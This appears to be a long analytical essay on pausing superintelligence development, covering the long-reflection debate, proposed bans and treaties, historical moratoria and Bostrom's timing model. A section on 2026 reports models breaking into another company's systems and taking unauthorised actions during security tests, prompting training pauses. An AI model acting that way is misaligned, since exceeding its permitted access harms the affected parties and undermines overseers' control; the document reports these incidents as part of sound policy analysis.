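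This exchange doesn't show that the delay would never end. People may learn to recognise a condition that they cannot yet define, and nobody had shown that human judgement cannot improve enough. Still, a government that enforced a ban would need a way to tell when to lift it, and Dai doesn't provide one. The overconfidence on his own list makes this harder, because people who overrate their competence are poor judges of when they have become competent. But that error would tend to end the delay too early, and Dai worries that humanity might stop the process out of collective overconfidence. A critic who fears endless delay has to explain why people would wait too long instead.

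Another commenter wanted to replace much of the list with the specific questions that people must answer before they do anything irreversible. The new list would be shorter and easier to argue about, and people could work through it one item at a time. The commenter saw morality as rules that helped tribes survive, and so thought there was no true moral theory for philosophers to find. The commenter also thought the main obstacle was the difficulty of large-scale cooperation, which is more a political problem than a philosophical one.

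### How much the long reflection requires

The idea of a long reflection comes mainly from Ord and from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects many of the early statements. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined that humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, and that perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career, since civilisation might last for billions of years. In another interview that year he suggested a million years. According to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, other proposals range upward from "centuries (or more)", which was Ord's guess in his book *The Precipice* (2020). These are rough estimates of how long the work might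 take, with no fixed end date, but everyone who proposed the reflection expected it to end.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the long reflection, quotes Ord's book as saying that the ultimate aim is to reach a final answer about which future would be best for humanity. But Ord allows that reason may be unable to resolve every dispute. In that case people would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views, and in a note he discusses bargains in which different groups take different galaxies. The reflection could therefore succeed even if philosophers never agreed.

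Humanity also would not have to finish deliberating before it did anything important. In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Ord asks people to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their goal before each major step that might be irreversible. He expects life and progress in most areas to continue meanwhile, and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else. Settling other galaxies would take millions of years, so he thinks people could reasonably deliberate about that for even longer.

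People could meet this condition without settling philosophy. They might disagree about whether happiness or achievement matters more and still be confident that a good future contains no vast populations of suffering minds. *Reading List Preview* asks how anyone could know that the process was complete, but Ord allows action before the final answer is reached. His condition is vague in other ways, since he doesn't specify how confident people must be, and they could argue for a long time about which disagreements affect the broad shape of the future and which are details.

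MacAskill's version may not delay advanced AI at all. In one of the 2018 interviews, he imagined that engineers had already learned to control AI and that obedient systems were running the economy. Even then, he thought it would be reckless to tell those systems to work out what is right and do it. He wanted AIs to contribute arguments while people made the moral judgements, perhaps gradually handing over some of the decisions. AI that can run an economy is already advanced, so the long reflection he described would begin after people had built it.

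MacAskill has since made the long reflection one version of a broader idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best one possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Such a society might have great wealth, little risk of catastrophe and good ways to deliberate, without having chosen which future to aim for. He proposes viatopia as a guide for the transition to superintelligence and does not require agreement about ethics before it begins.

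### Ord's replies to Dai

In the 2026 discussion, Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed to happen before or after superintelligence. Ord replied that he had pictured it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. That seems to conflict with MacAskill's interview, although an AI-run economy need not involve superintelligence. Ord reasoned that humanity does not have to accept the risk of building superintelligence in order to think well. In an ideally managed world, he said, it would develop narrower and safer aids, similar to Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica.

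In his account, people would delay a technology that might cause an existential catastrophe until they were sure the risk was low, found that the risk was unavoidable, or worked out how to make a low-risk version. They would then adopt whatever they judged worth adopting. None of this requires a completed theory of ethics, and if the risk proved unavoidable, the delay could end with most of philosophy still unsettled.

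Ord complained that some critics, among them the economist Robin Hanson, attack a straw man in which the long reflection bans every new technology until someone proves it safe or the reflection ends. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had proposed this. They had in mind delaying radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. This is a fair answer to critics who imagine a thousand years of frozen technology, but it helps less against the delay objection, which is about AI in particular. Narrow tools might cure many diseases, but if superintelligence would have cured the rest much sooner, restricting only superintelligence would still do a lot of harm.

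Ord saw little conflict between his proposal and Dai's, and read Dai's list as describing how people would have to change during a long reflection. He was not fully convinced by the list, and was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. He also wanted the reflection to produce scientific knowledge about what humanity can achieve and the trade-offs of each path.

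They disagreed more clearly about whether safety from other catastrophes must come first. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers and build good defences before settling down to think. Dai doubted that this would make humanity secure. Even if humanity had dealt with every other threat, its own flaws might lead it to lock in the wrong values or end the process too soon, and either mistake could permanently destroy its potential. He therefore expected real security only once the self-correction was largely finished.

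Ord replied that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He did not want to give the reflection a formal structure, so he was less worried that a bad initial design would doom it. He admitted that removing all the traps before reflecting was a simplification. In *The Precipice* he had acknowledged that some ethical questions might be too urgent to leave until humanity was secure.

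The order affects how dangerous the delay would be. If Ord is right, most of the delay comes after catastrophe has become unlikely, so another century of thought adds little danger, but if Dai is right, humanity must do much of the work while still exposed. Ord's order has its own circularity problem. The EA Forum entry cites Hanson and another critic, Felix Stocker, for the argument that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection is supposed to inform those decisions. Ord could answer that people may take each of these steps once they are confident enough about the broad goal. But then some of the philosophy has to come before security, which moves him closer to Dai's position.

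### Public proposals for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures from across the political spectrum had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later counted more than 50,000 signatories. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead.

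Neither condition mentions moral philosophy. Scientists might agree that people could control a superintelligence while ethicists still disagreed about what to do with it. People can investigate whether both conditions are met, for instance through scientific reviews and opinion polls, although the text does not specify how broad the consensus must be or who decides. The words "not lifted before" make the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met.

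The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute also reported a US poll in which 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. If those answers reflect settled opinion, much of the public's opposition is conditional, and evidence of safety could produce some of the buy-in that the second condition demands.

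Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement, discussed the disagreement over these conditions in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wants the risk of everyone dying, and of humanity losing control over the future, to be very low but "not zero". He does not think anyone can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe, so he does not require proof. In his view, people would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building it has large downsides too.

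The policy writer Dean Ball told defenders of the Statement that he would have stayed silent if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until someone had proved it safe, because he could not see how existing research could continue under that rule. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. Even so, Ball's complaint is separate from the delay objection. A conditional ban may need to permit research that a permanent ban could forbid, since somebody has to produce the evidence needed to lift the ban.

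One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones. The reader suspected that the Statement was an excuse to suppress publicly visible AI more or less forever. Most of those inventions spread before anyone asked for a scientific consensus or the public's consent, so their history shows that societies rarely impose such conditions in advance, not that the conditions are impossible to meet. Public buy-in may be the harder condition to meet, because people can keep opposing a technology for reasons unrelated to its safety.

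The other prominent proposal is a treaty that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares drafted for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". According to its notes, such treaties are common and do not necessarily last for ever. A new trade agreement replaced the 1947 one in 1994, and the United States left a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 that had no end date.

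The draft has no clause on how AI development could resume. The parties would hold a review every three years, but all of them would have to accept any amendment, so a single government could block it. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still act against it, with military force as a last resort. Yudkowsky and Soares say they left out a plan for the future of AI because governments would find it harder to agree on one than on stopping the race.

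They do plan for the ban to end. On another page of the site, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer "No". They expect that researchers will eventually find more efficient ways to build AI, or that some rogue group will evade the ban. They also think a permanent regime would be a poor choice, since they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. They want the ban to last long enough, perhaps several decades, for biotechnology to make some humans much more intelligent. These enhanced researchers would have a chance of handling the transition to superintelligence correctly on the first attempt.

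So "unlimited duration" means that the treaty has no expiry date. Its drafters want the ban to end, and they hope for better engineers, not a finished moral theory. But they state that hope only in an explanation for readers, which would not bind governments. A critic could reasonably ask for a clause in the treaty that says what would allow work to resume.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a similar model agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin between the United States and China, which could amend it by consensus, and it too has a review every three years. It is meant to give the world "breathing room" for better coordination and for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. It would prohibit training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of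 the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It is one of the strictest proposals in terms of how much AI development it would stop, but it sets no philosophical condition.

### If the answer is never

Some advocates of caution are willing to abstain permanently. *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023) argues against developing superhuman general-purpose AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever", on the grounds that people would probably lose control of it. A LessWrong post, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, addresses people who favoured a ban but refused to sign a one-sentence statement supporting it because the statement did not say how the ban would end. The post replies that any ban can end in the ordinary way, when scientists and the public come to support lifting it and politicians act. It adds that if humanity never becomes confident enough to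 lift the ban, the problem may be too hard for humans to solve, which would be a reason to have the ban.

This directly attacks the reductio. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone however long people prepared, nobody should build it, even though its benefits would be lost. Similarly, a regulator makes no mistake by never approving a poisonous drug, however much people wish it were safe.

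The argument works best as a point about facts, because the cost of a fact is no evidence against it. The philosophical standard is a policy, however, and the costs of a policy are part of what makes it right or wrong. Someone who accepts permanent abstention still has to show that it is better than building advanced AI at the lowest risk that people can achieve. Suppose a future with AI that goes well has value A, a future without advanced AI has value N, and a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building has the higher expected value when

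(1 − p) × A > N, or equivalently p < 1 − N/A.

If the future without advanced AI would be nine-tenths as good as a successful one with it, people should build it only if the risk is below 10 per cent. If the future without it would be only half as good, they should build it at any risk below 50 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing, which would lower the acceptable risk. The case for "never" depends heavily on the alternative, so it is much stronger for people who expect humans to become far more capable without superhuman machines than for people who expect civilisation to stagnate.

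A government might never feel ready to lift a ban because the danger is permanent, or partly because the ban restricts research and so prevents scientists from gathering evidence that the risk has fallen. MIRI's agreement would allow some specialised training runs for safety research, which would reduce this second problem but not remove it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* admits that a ban might stay in place after lifting it was justified, and cites nuclear power and the US Food and Drug Administration as examples of excessive caution.

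Unsettled philosophy is a weaker reason never to build advanced AI than a lasting danger of extinction is. Philosophers may never agree about Newcomb's problem, but an AI that got it wrong would not ruin the future as a result. Someone making a philosophical case for never building advanced AI would have to identify questions on which a mistake would be disastrous, and show that the mistake could not be corrected however carefully the AI was built.

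## Would a temporary halt become permanent?

A temporary halt can end only if somebody judges that the condition for going ahead has been met, and then persuades or overrules everyone who disagrees. Critics have described several ways this might never happen, even if the condition were only broad scientific agreement on safety. If they are right, a ban on advanced AI could last forever even though people had found answers good enough to act on. The delay objection would then not need to assume that humanity can never settle philosophy.

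### Habit and veto

The EA Forum entry on the long reflection cites two early versions of this worry. In one, from October 2021, Hanson observes that small local choices tend to push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that could be undone only at enormous cost. To prevent such changes for centuries, governments would need to coordinate far more closely than they would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this would amount to world government. People living under it would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group that preferred it could veto ending it, and it might continue forever.

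Some of Ord's remarks invite the point about consensus. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*), he hoped for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. In a note to *The Precipice*, he suggested that humanity might require a large supermajority before taking any option that closed off many others. Such a rule guards against a rash majority, but it also lets a minority prolong a halt. If resuming requires three-quarters of the votes, slightly more than a quarter can block it.

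Ord told Dai that he does not want to give the reflection a formal structure, which removes much of this difficulty. A reflection that is only a widespread habit of caution has no constitution to amend and no vote for a minority to block. But a halt to superintelligence cannot be so informal, because somebody has to stop the people who would build it anyway. Ord also expects most technology to keep advancing, so people would not lose their taste for change in general. They might still come to regard superintelligence as something that decent societies do not build, much as many people now regard human cloning.

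Felix Stocker made a related point in 2020. He doubted that humanity could sustain a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years without authoritarian institutions to keep people from following their own short-term interests, and he asked why a society that had managed it would ever want to stop. Such a society might find it hard to stop even if it had begun deliberating in order to act. It would have spent most of its history discouraging impatience, and its most respected institutions would exist to carry on the discussion, so their members would have to decide that their own work was finished. This worry applies mainly to reflections that last for many generations. After a pause of ten or twenty years, many people would still remember why it began and what they had been doing before.

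### Putting off the launch

A halt could also become permanent through procrastination, even if nobody wanted it to last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two forms of this in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). One comes from the way people discount the future. They care much less about a cost next week than about the same cost today, but they hardly distinguish between a cost in ten years and one in eleven. Bostrom compares this to someone who has resolved to swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent a minute to explain the swimmer's behaviour, which would be absurd in any other context.

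A government could balk in the same way. Suppose that launching an AI causes fear and disruption worth 6 units that year and brings benefits worth 10 units the year after, and that officials count everything beyond the current year at half its value. A launch planned for next year looks worthwhile, because half of 10 minus half of 6 is 2. When that year arrives, the disruption counts in full, and half of 10 minus 6 is −1. The officials therefore postpone the launch by a year, which again looks worth 2, and a year later they do the same. The numbers are invented, but with any numbers that follow this pattern, officials who sincerely intend to go ahead would keep postponing forever.

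A temporary halt could also become permanent even if decision-makers are consistent. Healthy middle-aged people can wait for a safer launch because most of them will still be alive in twenty years, but the old and the gravely ill often can't. If the people in charge always come from the healthier group, they may decide to wait twenty years. By then, a new group of the same age would have replaced them and would make the same decision for the same reason.

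This kind of delay could last forever only if the risk never fell to a level that a healthy 45-year-old would accept. As safety research lowers the risk, each further year of waiting reduces it by less, while people keep dying of ordinary causes at much the same rate. Eventually even healthy people would do better to launch. Power also may not stay with the middle-aged, since the US presidents who took office in 2021 and 2025 were both 78. The swimmer's problem is more persistent, because lowering the risk of catastrophe does not remove people's reluctance to accept disruption today. The usual remedy is to commit in advance, for instance with a law that automatically permits the launch once certain tests are passed.

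### Why a stronger ban is harder to leave

How likely a halt is to become permanent depends a good deal on who imposes it. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily slows down and uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. Governments could instead allow development once a system met certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he expects officials to struggle to write sensible standards precisely enough.

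A temporary halt is most likely to become permanent under a tightly enforced global ban, because no country would continue development. When only some countries ban a technology, they can see what it does in the others. They may learn that their fears were exaggerated, or they may lift their bans for fear of falling behind as the others grow richer. A global ban would remove both reasons to reconsider.

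Looser bans have different problems. Work may continue in secret or move to the least cooperative states, and countries that suspect one another of cheating may come into conflict. If a national ban exempts defence, research may shift from companies to the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Bostrom also worries that people who had been through a premature pause would consider it pointless and refuse another when it was needed. If governments ignored the calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, the people who made them would lose credibility.

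He also describes a technical problem known as overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while governments forbid large AI systems, developers could make a sudden leap when the ban ends, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. That risk gives officials a reason to extend the ban, and each extension makes the eventual leap larger. In an extreme case, the ban would last until people could build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, and governments could no longer control them.

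Some supporters of a pause reply that a ban that allowed such an overhang would be badly designed, and that a good one would also restrain chips and algorithms. They add that governments already control nuclear material without a totalitarian world state, and that large data centres are no harder to find. The comparison is reasonable while dangerous AI needs large data centres. But restraining algorithms means restricting what researchers may study and publish, so a ban wide enough to prevent an overhang would be close to the kind that Bostrom expects to become permanent.

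### Rivalry and deadlines

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a world with one dominant power, or an international body that has broad discretion over the timing. Any country that broke a global halt might gain enormous wealth and military strength, and breaking it would get easier as chips and algorithms improved. Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the ban they propose to last forever.

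Critics sometimes argue both that nobody would respect a halt and that it would never end. These objections are hard to combine against the same proposal, because whatever tempts governments to cheat also makes a permanent halt less likely. Any halt that leaves several rival powers able to build AI will probably end early. That answers the objection that a halt would never end, but it creates a problem for advocates of caution. One government's cheating could end the halt whether or not anyone had become wiser, and the first to resume may well be the least careful.

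An expiry date is a more orderly safeguard because people who want to extend the ban have to win the argument, rather than those who want to resume. Hanson's veto then works in the opposite direction. If renewal takes three-quarters of the votes, a small group can end the halt, and nobody can prolong it by putting off a decision. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group best known for a grim forecast it published in 2025, has proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

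Setting an end date does not guarantee that a halt will be temporary. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the German government put its plan to let reactors run longer on hold for three months and took the oldest ones off the grid. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor, and the last three shut down in April 2023. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required its members to decide after 25 years whether to keep it going, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In both cases the people who wanted an extension had to argue for it, and they won. A halt can also expire before anyone knows how to proceed safely.

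A scheduled review is a weaker safeguard against permanence than an expiry date, because the old rule stands unless the reviewers agree to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty and MIRI's model agreement both rely on reviews.

### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have stopped promising or profitable activities before, and some of those halts had stated conditions for ending.

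| What stopped | When it began | Stated condition for ending | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to contain them | Scientists agreed on safeguards in February 1975; US guidelines followed in June 1976 |
| US funding for certain gain-of-function research | October 2014 | A new federal policy, after a review of risks and benefits | The government lifted the pause in December 2017 |
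| Commercial whaling | Adopted in July 1982, in effect from the 1985–86 season | A full assessment of whale stocks by 1990, after which members would consider new catch limits | Still in force |

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on some work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. In the letter they also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew from the start roughly when they would have to decide what to do. At the meeting, held at Asilomar in California, they agreed that most experiments could go ahead with containment matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous should still wait. The National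 Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines, which it began to relax within a few years.

The gain-of-function research that worried the US government makes viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can study how this might happen in nature. In 2014 the government paused new federal funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016. The health department lifted the pause more than three years after it began, on the day the department published its new rules. But in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending another new policy.

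The whaling moratorium is the best evidence for the critics. Many members of the International Whaling Commission justified it at first by saying that nobody knew how many whales were left. The Commission's scientists then worked out a cautious method for setting catches, which the members accepted in principle in 1994. But the members never agreed on the inspection and enforcement rules to go with it, so the catch limits stayed at zero. Raising them takes three-quarters of the votes. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but the declaration had no effect on the limits. Hanson's veto works almost exactly this way, except that the group blocking change in the whaling case was nearly half the membership.

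The reasons for the ban had also changed. The original condition had required a count of whales, but several of the governments defending the ban had come to believe that killing whales for profit is wrong however many there are, so no count could satisfy them.

Both research pauses ended once somebody had written a set of rules, a task people can complete by working on it. Nobody had to show that the research was harmless. The pauses covered a limited range of experiments, and the researchers who had stopped wanted to start again and helped to design the safeguards. A funding agency or a government department could then authorise the work without needing the support of a supermajority of countries. Most members of the Whaling Commission, by contrast, had no whaling industry, so they lost very little by keeping the ban. The promise of a review by 1990 did not help the whalers much, because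 the members could hold the review and leave the limits unchanged.

The comparison with whaling is most worrying for the strict philosophical standard. A halt under that standard would rest from the start on the kind of reason that the whaling ban acquired later, one that no measurement can remove. The Statement on Superintelligence is less exposed to this problem, although its demand for public support could become a similar obstacle. At first, only two parties could block a change to MIRI's agreement.

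Economic pressure makes permanence less likely for AI than for whaling, which was a small and shrinking industry by 1982. Genetic engineering soon supported a large industry, and the companies that build AI are already among the most valuable in the world. Even the whaling ban did not stop Norway, which had lodged an objection, from resuming commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland followed in 2006, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to do the same. Countries might be much less likely to defy an AI treaty that others could enforce with military strikes, so it might last longer.

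The research pauses are less reassuring than they seem, because officials deciding whether to end an AI halt may lack the kind of evidence that made it easy to relax the recombinant DNA rules. Biologists could test their fears about recombinant DNA with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. Researchers can test weaker AI systems in a similar way, but the results may not carry over to a superintelligence, and testing the superintelligence itself could be the dangerous step. Three well-known cases also cannot show how often moratoria become permanent, though they do show that it can happen even to a ban that came with a promise to reconsider it within a decade.

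### The delays of 2026

Delays in AI have so far been short, and companies have imposed the main ones on themselves. In the summer of 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, the pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for the latest models it planned to deploy. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had tried smaller ones.

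Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It stopped using its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had resumed most of this training by September. Some environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. These conditions are like those that ended the earlier research pauses, because employees can meet them by doing a defined piece of work.

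More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Such a mechanism would be harder for companies to abandon when it became inconvenient, so it would also carry more of the risk Bostrom describes, unless the rules specified how a slowdown ends.

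Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work, and so lost nothing by pausing. Another replied that if such a public claim were false,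 someone inside the company would probably expose it.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if it needed to, so the delay is open-ended. But Amodei is very unlikely to want a permanent halt. In the essay announcing the delay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

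Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week pause in pretraining at Anthropic delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group considers this estimate slightly too low. That is about one day of real delay for every two or three weeks announced. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

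Amodei also promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The group expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The group estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

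These delays fit Bostrom's description of a leader using up its advantage, and rivals a few months behind limit how long they can last. For now, the companies are more likely to resume too early than never to resume. We can infer little from this about a treaty, which would be meant to remove the pressure from rivals.

Lifland and his colleagues want to go much further than Amodei. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would end the pause and resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. If the talks succeeded, the slowdown is meant to last until people know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous AI systems safely, and the governments that signed the agreement would have to decide when that condition had been met.

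## What does delay cost people who are alive today?

Even if a halt ends on schedule, people who die during it miss any cures that advanced AI would have brought. Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument in the same 2026 paper in which he describes how pauses can become permanent. He takes the person-affecting view throughout and asks how the timing of superintelligence would affect the length and quality of existing people's lives.

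### Surgery or Russian roulette

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but can expect only a few more months without surgery. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to survive the wait.

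The simplest of his models compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He then supposes that superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

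(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

This calculation again compares building advanced AI with never building it, but measures value in years of life. The limit is so high because the life people could gain is 35 times as long as the life they would risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Unequal access would also lower it. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got the treatments. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than a thousandth of a year, which would justify almost no risk. If a tenth of humanity got them and everyone else lived as before, the limit would be about 77 per cent.

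### How long to wait

The real choice is seldom between now and never, because safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom's timing model has four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the probability that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

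After t years the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and a share e^(−m₀t) of the people alive at the start are still living. Their expected years of life, counted from today, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years afterwards, for people who survive both the wait and the launch.

The best moment comes when another year of waiting would gain as much as it loses. Let p be the risk at that moment, and measure gains and losses as fractions of the 1,400-year prize. Waiting a year gains about r × p through better safety, plus m₁ for the year of ordinary life itself. It loses m₀ × (1 − p), because some people die before a launch that would have saved them. Gain and loss are equal when

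p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

People should therefore wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when it gets there, which takes

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] years.

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19 per cent, and the risk reaches it after about 9.4 years. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

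If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, r is about 0.01 and the threshold rises to 69 per cent. At any starting risk below that, including the same 50 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once. If the starting risk is 90 per cent, the best wait is about 26 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
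| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(Bostrom's own table covers more cases and has one slip, which a commenter found. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

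The wait is short if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. It is also short if progress is very slow, because people keep dying while the launch gets hardly any safer. As the rate of progress r approaches zero, the threshold approaches 97 per cent, the limit from the simple model. With no progress, waiting gains nothing, so people should either launch immediately or never launch.

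In surveys, philosophers' opinions on the main questions hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. Opinion is not a measure of risk, so the surveys cannot be used to estimate r, but nothing in them suggests a fall of 10 per cent a year. Advocates of caution who stress how slowly philosophy advances therefore strengthen the case, in this model, for launching without it. If engineers steadily reduce the technical part of the risk while the philosophical part stays the same, the best policy is to wait for the engineers and then launch with the philosophy unfinished, unless the philosophical part is itself close to 97 per cent.

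The model does not lead to endless postponement. If the best wait is three years, repeating the calculation a year later gives two years, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. One commenter thought it would give three years again, making the wait endless, but that would happen only if the risk had not changed.

### Changing the assumptions

People often care less about benefits far in the future. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so a successful launch is less than twice as good as no launch. In the example where risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting slightly lengthens the best wait before launch, from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years, and if the risk never falls, the best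 choice is never to launch. Slow progress therefore favours an early launch at a starting risk of 20 per cent with or without discounting, but at 50 per cent it does so only if a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now.

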